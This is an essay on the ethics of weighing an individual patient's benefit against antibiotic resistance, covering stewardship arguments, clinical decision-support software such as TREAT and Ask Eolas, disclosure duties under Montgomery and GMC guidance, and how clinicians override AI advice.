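Many doctors would refuse to weigh a patient's benefit against resistance at all, and they have good reasons. Patients usually can't check a doctor's reasoning. They undress, answer intimate questions and take the drugs they are given because they believe the doctor is on their side. A defence lawyer who privately thinks an acquittal would endanger the public must still defend the client, and the courts protect the public by other means. Similarly, governments can protect future patients through sanitation, vaccination, limits on farm use and new drugs, without the doctor working against the patient. The danger to an undertreated patient is also immediate and often measurable, while withholding one course may never benefit anybody, and would not benefit a patient who dies for lack of the right drug.

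Simon Oczkowski, an intensive care doctor, writes in *Rationing of Antibiotics in the Critically Ill* (Oczkowski, 2017) that rationing "feels like a betrayal of the patient in front of us", but he defends it. He uses the physician Peter Ubel's definition of bedside rationing, in which a doctor withholds something that would be in the patient's best medical interest, does so mainly to benefit others, and has control over whether the patient gets it. Antibiotic stewardship in intensive care seems to meet this definition, because reducing antibiotics may lower a patient's chance of survival, and only a patient who survives can benefit from lower resistance later.

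Oczkowski doesn't think that label settles whether the practice is wrong. He thinks it can be fair if the process meets the philosopher Norman Daniels's conditions for rationing: decision-makers give their reasons openly, fair-minded people accept those reasons as relevant, decisions can be appealed, and someone enforces all this. He admits there is little evidence that stewardship in intensive care reduces resistant infections, though studies don't suggest it causes a large rise in deaths. The lack of evidence is a serious gap in his defence, because a fair process can't justify imposing a risk that achieves nothing.

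Giubilini (2017), in *Antimicrobial resistance and antimicrobial stewardship programmes*, replied to Oczkowski that antibiotic use is a tragedy of the commons, like overfishing, and that the answer to such a problem, rationing the resource, is "quite simple". But the rationing might happen away from the bedside. A national limit on which drugs hospitals stock would leave doctors free to do their best for each patient with the drugs they have.

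The comparison with the defence lawyer also has a weak point. In a courtroom, a prosecutor and a judge represent the public's interest, but nobody in a consulting room speaks for the person who will catch the resistant strain. Leibovici, Paul and Ezra gave this as the reason for doctors to take on that role. If a hospital installs software that counts harm to others, the doctor could in principle go back to being an advocate and argue against a recommendation that seems wrong for the patient.

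Prescribing that seems loyal to the patient sometimes has other motives. Jamrozik and Heriot argue that prescribers act for the patient, the community and themselves. A broad-spectrum antibiotic given out of fear of blame may help only the prescriber.

Much of stewardship isn't rationing under Ubel's definition, because it takes nothing valuable from the patient. In *Ethics of Antibiotic Course Duration*, Johnson, Heriot and Jamrozik (2026) examine mild to moderate pneumonia caught outside hospital. They cite 14 trials in which courses of three to five days cured as many patients as courses of five to 14 days, and a study that linked every ten extra days of antibiotics to a 3% increase in the risk of side effects. Yet about 80% of courses for respiratory infections in the United Kingdom, and at least 70% in the United States, run longer than guidelines recommend. They conclude that a doctor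 choosing between a short and a long course for such a patient faces no real ethical question, because the duties to the patient and to the public both favour the short course. They concede that the evidence linking shorter courses to less resistance is still limited, but the lower risk of side effects would be reason enough to choose the short course.

In the remaining cases, the patient does lose something. Medicine already accepts a few such losses. A trainee's first operations carry more risk than a senior surgeon's, and patients in clinical trials give extra blood samples that help only future patients. Research ethics is a useful model, and some bioethicists have applied it to antibiotics. When participants can't consent, the usual rule is that research that doesn't benefit them may add only minimal risk, or slightly more if the results would be exceptionally valuable.

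A decision-support system could have a similar ceiling alongside its weighting. It would recommend withholding a drug only if the added risk of death or lasting harm to the patient stayed below a fixed limit. The duty of loyalty seems to me to support such a ceiling much better than it supports a weighting of zero. Patients who expect their doctor not to endanger them don't usually expect the doctor to ignore everyone else to spare them a few days of discomfort.

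### Comparing complaints one at a time

Both the threshold formula and TREAT add up harms, so enough small harms can outweigh a large one. ReAct (2017), an international network that campaigns on antibiotic resistance, considers a restriction on an antibiotic that might cause thousands of deaths now but make the drug last long enough to cure more people overall. On a purely aggregative view, the restriction would be right. ReAct thinks most people would find this conclusion incompatible with the human right to life and health.

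The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers an alternative called contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, one compares the strongest complaint that any individual on each side could make, without adding complaints together. Suppose a policy would shorten a million sore throats by a day each but also lead to one death from a resistant infection. The million days add up to about 2,700 years of sore throat, and someone who adds up harms might think preventing that is worth a life. For Scanlon, no single person with a sore throat has a complaint nearly as serious as the complaint of the person who dies.

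Michael Millar applied this to antibiotics in an article and then, at greater length, in a doctoral thesis. He holds that the main justification for using an antibiotic is to prevent irretrievable harm to the patient or to someone the patient might infect. Resistance already inflicts irretrievable harm on some people, so a person who would gain only a little from an antibiotic can't reasonably insist on having it. Millar concludes that the following uses can be rejected:

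- treating conditions that get better by themselves
- treating patients whose outcome the drug won't substantially change, such as those in the last stages of a terminal illness
- supplying antibiotics because someone wants them or will pay, for example over the counter or online
- using antibiotics to make farm animals grow faster.

These conclusions are sensible, and Millar reaches them without putting a value on resistance, but they concern the easier cases. It is harder to decide when both sides face a small chance of something terrible. One antibiotic course might raise a stranger's chance of death by one in a million. If we may discount a complaint by how unlikely the harm is, the stranger's complaint against a single course is tiny, and the woman with urinary symptoms has a stronger one about her days of pain. If we may not, the stranger's possible death outweighs any harm short of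 death on the other side.

Scanlon's theory is about general principles, so it is natural to compare policies instead of single courses of antibiotics. A policy of making everyone with mild urinary symptoms wait will probably lead to a few dangerous kidney infections over many thousands of patients. A policy of treating everyone at once will lead to some deaths from resistance. Somebody suffers irretrievable harm under each policy, and the strongest complaints are about equal. It is then hard to avoid counting the people on each side, which is the kind of adding up that contractualism was meant to replace. Millar (2014), in *Antibiotics and antibiotic resistance*, considers what principles the theory could provide under different levels of resource constraint, including where society can't guarantee everyone the minimum needed for a dignified life.

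A related idea in moral philosophy is the duty of easy rescue, which requires people to prevent serious harm to others when doing so is only a small burden. Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020), in their introduction to *Ethics and Drug Resistance*, summarise an argument by Giubilini and Savulescu that restrictions on antibiotics are easiest to justify when going without them would be an easy rescue. Because nobody knows beforehand whether it will be easy, the argument is stronger in rich countries, where a patient who gets worse can count on treatment. Giubilini and Savulescu also think the state owes something to people whose antibiotics it restricts, perhaps including compensation or health care. By this reasoning, advising the woman with urinary symptoms to wait would be much more defensible if the clinic will phone her with the result and see her the same day should she develop a fever.

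### Bolton and colleagues' table of utilities

In *Developing moral AI to support decision-making about antimicrobial use* (2022), Bolton, Badea and colleagues asked which moral theory designers should build into software that advises on antibiotics. They favoured utilitarianism and illustrated it by applying Jeremy Bentham's checklist to starting an antibiotic. Bentham, the philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, proposed judging an act by seven features of the pleasure or pain it causes.

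| Feature | Applied to starting an antibiotic | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | It may save the patient's life | Highly positive |
| Duration | Extra life is "immeasurable", while resistance will continue in the near future | Positive |
| Certainty | The drug may or may not help, and always carries some risk of resistance | Neutral without more information |
| Propinquity (how soon) | The drug can work at once, but resistance can also evolve at once | Neutral without more information |
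| Fecundity (whether more of the same will follow) | – | Unable to assign |
| Purity (whether the opposite will follow) | – | Unable to assign |
| Extent (how many people) | The drug affects the patient and those close to them, while resistance may affect everyone | Immensely negative |

Bolton and colleagues conclude that prescribing is justified only if the intensity and duration of the patient's benefit outweigh the negative effect on everyone else. They think this could happen only if the patient were a "utility monster". The philosopher Robert Nozick used this term for an imagined being that gets so much more out of every resource than other people do that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Bolton and colleagues think such a patient is unlikely to exist.

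Taken literally, this would rule out every antibiotic prescription, including one for a child with meningitis. They clearly don't intend that, since they also recommend software that weighs how likely a drug is to work against how likely it is to promote resistance. The mistake is in the last row of the table, which compares the benefit of one prescription with the suffering caused by resistance as a whole, rather than with the marginal harm of that prescription.

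Dividing the 1.14 million deaths attributable to resistance in 2021 by about 8 billion antibiotic prescriptions a year gives roughly one death for every 7,000 prescriptions. This average leaves out the contribution of farm animals and the deaths that today's prescriptions will cause later. Even if the true figure were ten times worse, at one death for every 700 courses, an antibiotic that lowered a septic patient's risk of dying by five percentage points would save one life for every 20 courses, or 35 lives for each death it caused through resistance. The patient need not be anyone special for this to hold. The result is different for someone whose only gain is a slightly shorter cough.

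The table has a second problem with probability. Bolton and colleagues give certainty its own row and mark it neutral, so the low probability that any particular stranger will be harmed does not reduce the "immense" figure at the bottom. In an expected-value calculation, it would. They say that AI models could supply the missing probabilities, which would change the table's conclusion as well as fill its gaps.

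It is also unclear whose happiness they want to count. They favour maximising "total-average" utility, which they describe as the average happiness of people alive now. Later, they appeal to justice, arguing that care should be fair to everyone, including people not yet born, and that most of the people who will ever need medicine don't exist yet. A system that maximised the average happiness of people alive now would ignore many of the patients whom the argument from justice is meant to protect.

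### Duties and virtues in software

Bolton and colleagues also consider building software on duties or virtues. In an ethics of duty, an act is right if it follows the right rules, which makes this approach easy to program. Their examples are the Hippocratic oath and the General Medical Council's list of a British doctor's duties, both of which put the care of the patient first. They object that these rules are general and were not written with antibiotic resistance in mind. That is a reason to write better rules, such as a limit on the risk to the patient, within which software could minimise resistance.

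Virtue ethics judges an act by what a person of good character would do. Software based on it might learn from clinicians regarded as models of good judgement. The Liverpool developers did something slightly similar when they derived weights from prescribers' rankings, though they didn't select the prescribers for virtue. Bolton and colleagues note that a good clinician still faces the original dilemma between preventing more deaths and taking personal responsibility for one patient. Justin Oakley, whose work Jamrozik and Selgelid summarise, thinks prescribers need virtues directed at the community, above all justice, as well as virtues directed at the patient. He thinks this matters most when the patient would gain little and the harm to society could be large. Most of the theories give the same advice in that situation, so it is little help in choosing between them.

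The published article recommends utilitarianism, but a draft, *Developing moral AI to support antimicrobial decision making* (Bolton, Badea and colleagues, 2022), was more open. It allowed that systems could use different ethical frameworks and "levels of tolerance" depending on the views of developers, regulators and users. The draft's position fits the state of the argument better, because a developer who adopts utilitarianism still has to estimate the harm of a course of antibiotics and decide whether strangers count as much as the patient.

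### A septic patient and a drug held in reserve

*Rational empiric antibiotic therapy in clinical practice and policy making* (Lambregts, 2021) describes a real case that tests these views. A Dutch hospital treated suspected sepsis with cefuroxime and gentamicin. Resistance was rising, and 8.8% of the Gram-negative bacteria in blood samples resisted the combination. Hardly any resisted carbapenems, which the Netherlands holds in reserve. The hospital's antibiotic committee had to decide whether to give every patient with suspected sepsis a carbapenem until the laboratory results came back.

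Only 6.7% of the patients had Gram-negative bacteria in their blood. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 0.59% chance that a patient has such an infection and the usual drugs won't work on it. The hospital would therefore have to give about 170 patients a carbapenem to treat one more of them effectively. Lambregts notes that the true number is lower, because some severe Gram-negative infections never show up in the blood. Sepsis kills 10% to 52% of patients, depending on the group, but studies disagree about how much difference the right first drug makes.

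A doctor who thinks only of the patient would probably want the carbapenem, since its side effects are rare, though it disturbs the gut bacteria more and carries a higher risk of *C. difficile*. Leibovici, Paul and Ezra's allowance for severe illness also supports using the carbapenem, as does a strict ceiling on risk. If the right drug lowers the risk of death by ten percentage points, keeping the old combination adds about 1 in 1,700 to each patient's risk of death, which would exceed a ceiling of 1 in 10,000.

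The threshold formula gives no firm answer. With the invented figures for severe illness, a 0.59% chance is just enough to justify the carbapenem for the patient's own sake, but it is well below the 1.5% threshold at a weighting of 1. The weighting would have to drop below 0.09 for the formula to support giving the drug, so halving it for severity wouldn't change the advice.

Published prices lead to a different conclusion. The highest of the main estimates puts the harm to other people at £105.76 per course, or about £18,000 for 170 courses. By the British benchmark of £20,000 for a year of full health, the benefit outweighs that harm if the right first drug gives the one extra patient at least 11 months of healthy life on average. If that drug cuts the risk of death by ten percentage points, each patient it saves would need to gain about nine healthy years. Many 50-year-olds would gain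 that much, but many frail 90-year-olds wouldn't. However, the price is an average for all antibiotics and may badly understate the loss of a drug with few replacements.

Better prediction could make the choice less stark. Lambregts suggests checking whether doctors can sort patients by risk before changing the policy for everyone. Suppose software could identify a tenth of the patients who had half the resistant infections. In that group, treating one more patient effectively would take 34 carbapenem courses instead of 170. Among the rest, the chance of needing the drug would fall to about 1 in 300. Those patients would still bear a risk for others, but a smaller one, and the hospital would use a tenth as much of the drug as it would if it gave it to everyone.

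### A dying patient

For patients close to death, an antibiotic may clear the infection and still do little for the person. *Ethical Issues Relating to the Use of Antimicrobial Therapy in Older Adults* (2001) reports that most patients and families want antibiotics even in terminal illness or advanced dementia, and that health professionals are often reluctant to refuse them.

Paul and Eliakim Raz added a prediction of death to TREAT in *Choosing wisely antibiotic treatment to reduce futile therapy*, a project that ended in 2017. They used the records of 11,884 elderly hospital patients to build a score for the risk of dying within 30 days from something other than infection. They tested it on 5,791 patients at two Israeli hospitals, where its predictive performance was above 0.8 (guessing would give 0.5). TREAT used the score to lower the survival benefit it assigned to an antibiotic for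 patients who would probably die soon anyway, which restricted treatment for 46 of 463 patients.

In the threshold formula, the change lowers *B* but does not alter the weighting. If a patient's likely death from heart failure cuts the benefit of treating pneumonia from 100 to 20, the threshold at a weighting of 1 rises from 1.5% to 7.5%. The threshold rises because the patient has less to gain from the drug, while harm to others counts the same as before.

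The case shows an ambiguity in reducing the weight given to resistance as severity increases. Someone dying of heart failure who also has pneumonia is as ill as almost anyone in the hospital, so a rule based on how sick patients are would give resistance almost no weight. The Liverpool severity factor has this weakness because it depends on an illness score and leaves out how long the patient could live if the infection were cured. The weighting should depend on how much the patient stands to lose without the drug.

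Even so, an antibiotic can relieve a dying patient's painful infection, and that relief is worth as much to someone with a week to live as to anyone else. A system that measures benefit mainly in survival will undervalue it. Three more weeks may also matter enormously to a patient whose son is on his way from abroad, so Millar's test, whether the drug would substantially change the outcome, partly depends on what the patient wants from the time left. Some patients with a high score will turn out not to have been dying. Adjusting for life expectancy also gives people with serious chronic illness less protection from infection because they are already unlucky, which many would consider unfair.

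Health workers in the project's survey thought that antibiotics at the end of life should be withheld in the same way as invasive procedures, yet 368 of 413 patients who died within 30 days had received them. This doesn't prove the treatment was futile, because the doctors didn't know who would die and some patients may have had a real chance of recovery. Infectious disease specialists who reviewed the advice were "more conservative" than the modified system, which probably means they were less willing to withhold treatment.

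Paul and Eliakim Raz also compared the average ecological cost of each set of choices, using prices that rise with the breadth of the drug. The average was $920 for the doctors' prescriptions, $346 for the original TREAT and $284 for the version that factored in approaching death. The original TREAT therefore achieved about nine tenths of the saving without restricting anyone's treatment on the grounds that they were expected to die.

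## Whether the patient must be told and may refuse

Doctors who choose a narrower antibiotic partly for other people's sake don't usually ask the patient first. Leibovici, Paul and Ezra treated this as a separate dilemma from whether the extra risk to the patient is justified. They saw no way to reconcile the practice with the patient's autonomy, and concluded that future patients' right to suffer less harm outweighs the present patient's right to take part in the decision.

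"Sharing in the decision" covers several things that a patient might want. The woman with mild urinary symptoms might want to know that software advised her doctor, or that it counted harm to other people against treating her. Or she might want the antibiotic. She could be entitled to know both facts without being entitled to the drug.

### Refusing a drug and keeping quiet about it

If every patient could insist on the strongest treatment, many probably would, and resistance would rise. This is a reason to deny patients that power, but not in itself a reason to keep them uninformed, because telling a patient why they aren't getting a drug doesn't increase resistance. Similarly, a surgeon can't give a liver to everyone who needs one, but that doesn't justify hiding the waiting list from patients.

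Patients can also use the information. A woman who hears that a prediction came from her records might mention a kidney infection missing from them because a hospital abroad treated it last year. If she knows waiting carries some risk to her, she has more reason to watch for a fever and come back quickly if she gets one.

Withholding this information from patients would be easier to defend if telling them led to more prescribing. A patient who learns that strangers' interests counted against her may push harder for the drug, and a tired doctor may give in. Leibovici, Paul and Ezra's conclusion depends on this effect being fairly large. Secrecy could also backfire, since a patient who finds out later may not believe the next doctor who truthfully says an antibiotic won't help her.

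Mertz and Mertz thought consent and restraint might be compatible. They compared restrained prescribing to care in a teaching hospital, where patients tacitly agree that a junior doctor may treat them. They suggested that people who accept antibiotics tacitly agree to less than maximal treatment unless their life is in danger. But a patient can usually see that the doctor is a trainee, and can ask for someone else. Few patients know that their antibiotic was chosen partly to protect other people, and nobody can agree, even tacitly, to something they have never heard of. Mertz and Mertz also called for studies of what patients would accept, and suggested that informed patients might accept a narrower drug for ethical reasons, in which case doctors would lose little by telling them.

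Modlin would avoid the problem by justifying restraint through the patient's own risks, such as side effects, and discussing those with the patient. That explanation is honest when the drug would do the patient more harm than good. But a doctor who told the woman with urinary symptoms that waiting was best for her would be misleading her, because on the invented figures the advice to wait depends on counting the effects on other people.

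### Software that adapts to the patient's values

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raised a similar worry about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments for doctors by how long patients survived free of disease. Some people with advanced cancer would prefer a shorter life without the side effects of chemotherapy. McDougall argued that a fixed and hidden value threatens shared decision-making, because doctor and patient may think the computer has worked out the right answer. She thought it wasn't enough to discuss the patient's wishes after the ranking appears, and called for "value-flexible" systems that let those wishes shape the ranking from the start.

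In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci replied that Watson gives advice and that the doctor and patient still make the decision. Doctors have always chosen the order in which they present options, so the danger of steering patients isn't new. Di Nucci also thought such systems could take account of individual values better than overworked oncologists do, but ended by worrying that adding the patient's point of view could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. These last two points conflict, though a system could avoid this by showing its medical predictions separately from the values it applies to them.

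The distinction between advice and decision helps less if the person deciding doesn't know what went into the advice. A doctor who reads "no antibiotic today" can't tell whether the software rated an infection as unlikely, or as fairly likely but gave resistance a high weight. Di Nucci's worry about opaque advice therefore applies to antibiotic software even if the software ignores the patient's wishes, because its recommendation already includes harm to others.

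*Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) proposed a way to measure the problem that worried McDougall. Researchers who study decision aids, such as leaflets that help patients choose between treatments, check whether people end up with the option that fits their own values. The paper suggested applying this test, called value-congruence, to software like Watson. For antibiotics, the test would show how often a system leads patients away from what they would have chosen. But a system that counts harm to others is meant to do this sometimes, so a low score wouldn't prove that it was badly designed.

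McDougall's proposal suits cancer treatment because the same person bears the side effects and gains or loses the months of life. With antibiotics, a patient who sets the weighting on resistance to zero gets the drug, but some of the harm from resistance falls on people who had no say. Her values are a good guide to how much she minds a day of pain, but they give her no special authority over how much a stranger's illness counts.

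Part of the threshold formula concerns only the patient, and software could follow her wishes on that part. Suppose she drives a bus and can't easily stop for a toilet, so prompt relief is worth 50% more to her than to most people. That raises *B* from 10 to 15 and, at a weighting of 1, lowers her threshold from 15% to 10%. With a 12% chance of infection, she would now get the antibiotic. If instead she had reacted badly to antibiotics before, doubling her expected harm from side effects would raise the threshold to 20%, and she would wait. In both cases, harm to others counts the same as it does for everyone else.

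Patients could learn to exaggerate their discomfort to get an antibiotic, as some no doubt do now. A doctor can at least question them about it, which is harder for software that takes a discomfort rating from a slider. A patient who gives resistance more weight than the software does needs no special setting, because she can decline the antibiotic.

### The TREAT trial's consent waiver

Ethics committees in Israel and Germany waived the requirement for patients' consent in the randomised trial of TREAT because doctors kept the final choice. Leaving the choice to doctors made sense as a safeguard against bad advice from new software, because they could ignore any recommendation they thought was dangerous.

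The reason is weaker for a system in routine use. In the INSPIRE trial of urinary infections, doctors also kept the final choice and refused most of the prompts they saw, but they ordered fewer extended-spectrum drugs to begin with. The 10% threshold may therefore have affected patients whose doctors never saw a prompt. Doctors' final choice protects patients from a system's weighting if doctors ignore the system, as they came to ignore TREAT, but it gives less protection the more the system changes prescribing.

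The doctor also made the final choice, but the patient bears the risk. A doctor who agrees with the software's weighting will apply it without the patient hearing of it. The committees waived consent to research, which doesn't settle what doctors must tell patients in ordinary care.

Doctors consult guidelines, pharmacists and textbooks every day without listing them, so it's fair to argue that they needn't name the software either. But they should still tell a patient when possible harm to strangers affected her treatment. Some of those other sources also hold back drugs for the sake of other people, and the patient has the same interest in knowing this whether the weighting came from a program or a printed guideline.

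### What British doctors must disclose

The leading UK case on what doctors must tell patients is the Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this because most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which the obstetrician thought was against their interests. The baby was badly injured.

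The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risk in the treatment they recommend, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Whether a risk is material depends on what the patient hopes to gain and on the risks of the alternatives, as well as on its probability, so it can't be decided by a fixed percentage.

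The judges allowed doctors to withhold information that would seriously damage the patient's health, and to act without discussion when treatment is urgent and the patient can't decide. They said doctors must not use the first exception to stop a patient from making a choice they disagree with. Keeping quiet about antibiotics so that patients won't ask for them looks much like what the obstetrician did. Leibovici, Paul and Ezra could answer that she was protecting women from their own choices, whereas a doctor who limits antibiotics is protecting other people. That is a moral difference, but neither of the court's exceptions allows doctors to withhold information to protect other people.

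Doctors largely decide which alternatives are reasonable. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023), a barristers' note on a later Supreme Court case, explains that the test is professional practice. Broadly, a doctor may leave out an option if a responsible body of medical opinion would agree that it isn't reasonable, provided that opinion is logically defensible. But a doctor can't mention only their preferred treatment when others are also reasonable.

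It is unclear how this test applies to an option that a doctor rules out to protect other people. Doctors are experts on how likely an infection is to spread to the kidneys, but not on how much a stranger's illness should count. In *Montgomery*, the judges refused to let professional practice decide which risks to disclose, partly because differences between doctors could reflect their attitudes to patients instead of medical science. Differences in the weighting could also reflect doctors' attitudes, though neither case involved a treatment withheld to protect others.

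The General Medical Council's *Decision making and consent*, which sets standards for British doctors, goes further. It requires them to explain their reasons when they recommend an option and to describe reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing. If harm to others is one of the reasons, an honest explanation has to include it. Doctors should also mention, where relevant, any treatment they believe would benefit the patient more than those they or their organisation can offer. So patients may be entitled to hear about a treatment they can't have, a possibility that Leibovici, Paul and Ezra's conclusion leaves out.

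The Council lets doctors postpone part of the discussion if they tell the patient there is more to discuss, record what they left out and arrange to come back to it. This would suit someone with sepsis who starts a narrower drug overnight and is well enough to talk the next day.

### Guidance on AI in 2026

Guidance on telling patients about AI is newer and mostly concerns whether doctors used it. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (March 2026) has some of the clearest rules. For low-risk AI, a simple statement is enough. When high-risk AI influences a clinical decision, the doctor must tell the patient explicitly. If AI plays a significant role in diagnosis or treatment, the doctor needs informed consent and should explain how care will change if the patient refuses.

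A patient who refuses the software is still subject to a weighting, because her doctor has one too, as the differences between Danish clinics suggest. The doctor may never have put that weighting into words, whereas someone could in principle look up the software's.

British guidance is looser. The General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* says it is "important to discuss" such technologies with patients, along with other options, uncertainties and limitations. The magazine HSJ (2026) reported in July that the Council had received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. According to the UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare recommended a "proportionate approach" to keeping patients informed in September, after patients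 told it they wanted to know when AI was used in their care. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that ministers accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October.

Neither medical council asks doctors in its AI guidance to say whose interests a system counts. A doctor could follow the New Zealand rules by telling the woman that a computer program helps with decisions about antibiotics, without telling her that it had weighed her discomfort against other people's infections.

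Doctors can't explain a weighting they don't know. To explain it honestly in a ten-minute appointment, they would need the developer to describe it in a sentence or two of plain language.

### What the woman with urinary symptoms should hear

If she lives in the United Kingdom, her doctor should tell her that she probably doesn't have an infection, but that there is about a one in eight chance she does. The doctor should add that waiting could mean a few more days of burning and a small risk of a kidney infection, and that an antibiotic today could prevent this but has side effects. *Montgomery* covers these risks and benefits because they are hers, provided that immediate treatment is a reasonable alternative. Even if a doctor could properly rule out immediate treatment at a 12% chance of infection, she would still need to know the risks of waiting.

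The doctor should also mention that the clinic's software recommended waiting, partly because antibiotics make infections harder to treat in other people. The duty to say this comes more clearly from the General Medical Council's rule on explaining reasons than from the case law, which is about risks to the patient. Saying it would take perhaps 20 seconds. The patient may well accept waiting, especially if the clinic promises to phone with the result.

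If she still wants the drug, her doctor doesn't have to prescribe it just because she asks. The General Medical Council tells doctors not to provide a treatment if, after discussion, they think it wouldn't serve the patient's needs, though they should explain why and mention the patient's right to a second opinion. This guidance fits a request for antibiotics for a cold, but it fits her case badly because, on the invented figures, the antibiotic would serve her needs and the objection is the harm to others.

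A refusal on those grounds would be easier to justify if it were based on a public rule. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court recognised that the treatment doctors can offer also depends on institutional decisions about resources and costs, which patients can in principle challenge under public law. A health service could adopt a policy on antibiotics for mild symptoms and defend it against such a challenge. She would have no comparable policy to challenge if the refusal depended on a number that a software company chose and never published.

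Her doctor could also offer a back-up prescription, to use only if her symptoms get worse or don't improve within a day or two. She would then decide for herself when the discomfort was bad enough to take the drug, and she might never take it if the discomfort passed.

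## What clinician override can and cannot correct

The doctor treating the woman with urinary symptoms could also ignore the software and give her an antibiotic at once. The ethics committees that waived consent in the TREAT trial relied on this freedom. How well overrides protect patients, and whether they can correct a bad weighting, depend on why doctors disagree with the software and how often they override it when they do.

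### Facts, predictions and values

Suppose the doctor learns that the woman is flying tonight to a research station two days' travel from the nearest clinic. An untreated infection would be much more dangerous there, so the benefit of treating her today, *B*, is higher than the software assumed. If the doctor overrides the software for this reason, the doctor is accounting for a missing fact without changing the weighting, and the designers would probably want that.

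The doctor might instead doubt the 12% estimate. Perhaps the software was trained on data from hospital patients, and the doctor has seen many women with these symptoms turn out to have infections. Laboratory results from many patients can settle this disagreement. If about 12 in every 100 women like her have an infection, the estimate was right.

Or the doctor might accept the 12% and everything else the software assumed about the patient, but think she shouldn't put up with days of burning to protect strangers. This doctor rejects the weighting, and no laboratory result can show who is right. Only this kind of override reopens the moral question of how much harm to others should count.

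A doctor might also think the software overestimates *E*, the harm that one course of antibiotics does to other people. That is a factual dispute, but nothing in a consulting room helps to resolve it, so a doctor who disputes the estimate is hard to distinguish from one who rejects the weighting. A hospital that knows only that doctors overrode 40% of recommendations can't tell whether the system needs more data, a better model or a different weighting.

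### How often doctors follow the advice

On the wards that used TREAT in its randomised trial, 297 patients had confirmed infections. Doctors gave 134 of them, or 45%, one of the system's top three choices. TREAT changed the treatment of fewer than 134 patients, because some doctors would have picked the same drug anyway.

Treatment was appropriate for 73% of patients on these wards, so even if TREAT's top choices always worked, at least 28% of patients got an effective drug that wasn't among them. Some of those drugs may have been broader than necessary, which a count of effective treatments doesn't measure.

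Doctors can agree with the software much more often when it already has laboratory information. OneChoice recommends drugs for bloodstream infections after rapid tests on the bacteria. In a study in Lima by Hueda-Zavaleta and colleagues, the choices of 94 doctors matched one of its recommendations in 96.1% of evaluations and its top recommendation in 74.6%. The doctors weren't using OneChoice to treat patients, so these figures measure how often they agreed with it, not how often they would follow its advice. One of the reviewers works for a vendor of such software.

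In the same study, infection specialists agreed with OneChoice more than other doctors did (0.78 versus 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Non-specialists write many of the antibiotic prescriptions in hospitals, so they would have the most opportunities to override it. Some of their disagreements may reflect something they know about the patient, but others probably come from knowing less about the bacteria.

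Doctors seem more willing to accept advice from a colleague than from a computer prompt. *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions*, a review of programmes for pneumonia patients, cites a study in which doctors accepted 78% of pharmacists' recommendations. In the INSPIRE urinary trial, doctors who saw a prompt switched only about one patient in ten. The comparison is rough because these were different decisions in different hospitals. But a doctor can argue with a pharmacist, who may know the patient or change the advice.

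### Doctors who followed the cautious advice

*How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, from CAMO-Net, a research network on antibiotic use, summarises a British experiment published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Bolton, who had earlier recommended utilitarian software for antibiotics, led the study, which tested advice on when patients can safely move from an intravenous antibiotic to an oral one. Switching early is usually better for patients and hospitals, but doctors often put it off.

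*AI support shifts antibiotic switching decisions* describes a study of 42 clinicians from 23 hospitals, including consultants, trainees and pharmacists. Each clinician decided whether the patient could switch in 12 written cases, for a total of 504 decisions. They always had the patient's data and a national decision aid. For some cases, they also saw recommendations from an AI model and from a program that applied guidelines.

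In most cases, the advice made no meaningful difference. Clinicians often kept to their own view when the AI was wrong, which CAMO-Net presents as evidence against over-reliance on software. They were more easily persuaded not to switch. In one case where both programs advised against switching, most clinicians who saw the advice chose not to switch, while most who didn't see it chose to switch. Across all the decisions, clinicians were slightly less likely to switch when they had the software's help, even though the tool was meant to support earlier switching. The experiment can't separate the AI's influence from that of the guideline program.

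Doctors may use software partly to justify being cautious. If they do the same with advice about starting antibiotics, they will readily accept a recommendation to treat and question a recommendation to wait. This is a guess based on decisions about keeping patients on intravenous antibiotics, where the patient gets an antibiotic either way.

Half the clinicians disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions. Many of them may have been right, since a few people changing their minds can produce an average effect, but their answers are still a reason not to rely on doctors' own accounts of how software affects them. The clinicians opened the AI's explanations only 9% of the time, and reading one took about a quarter of the time they spent on a case. If developers disclosed a weighting only on an optional page, doctors would usually decide without looking at it.

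### Fewer errors with Ask Eolas

Ask Eolas is a language model that answers questions from a hospital's own guidelines and links to the passages it used. In *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through 'Ask Eolas' (language model)*, Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues (2026) tested it on simulated cases with 45 doctors, pharmacists and nurses at a London teaching hospital. They randomly assigned 15 to Ask Eolas, 15 to an ordinary guideline app and 15 to the guidelines as PDF files.

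All 15 people who used Ask Eolas wrote an error-free prescription, compared with nine who used the app and seven who used the PDFs. An error meant any departure from the hospital's guidelines, even prescribing nine days of treatment instead of ten. Most errors in the PDF group were wrong doses or durations, often because people had misread a complicated flowchart. Ask Eolas seems good at preventing such errors, though the study was small and its participants may have been unusually keen on the software.

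The clinicians made their own decision before they saw the advice, which is a sensible protection against deferring to software because it makes any disagreement obvious. But everyone in the Ask Eolas group followed the guidelines in the end. Waldock and colleagues say they chose cases where following them was right, so the study can't show whether these clinicians would have departed from the guidelines for a patient who needed something else. The Ask Eolas group's median confidence was 94 out of 100, compared with 72 with the PDFs and 68 with the app. Such confidence could make them slower to notice an exception.

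The study also does not test disagreement over how to weigh a patient's benefit against resistance. Hospital guidelines apply such a weighting whenever they prefer a narrower-spectrum drug that is slightly more likely to fail, and the scoring counted anyone who rejected that preference as mistaken.

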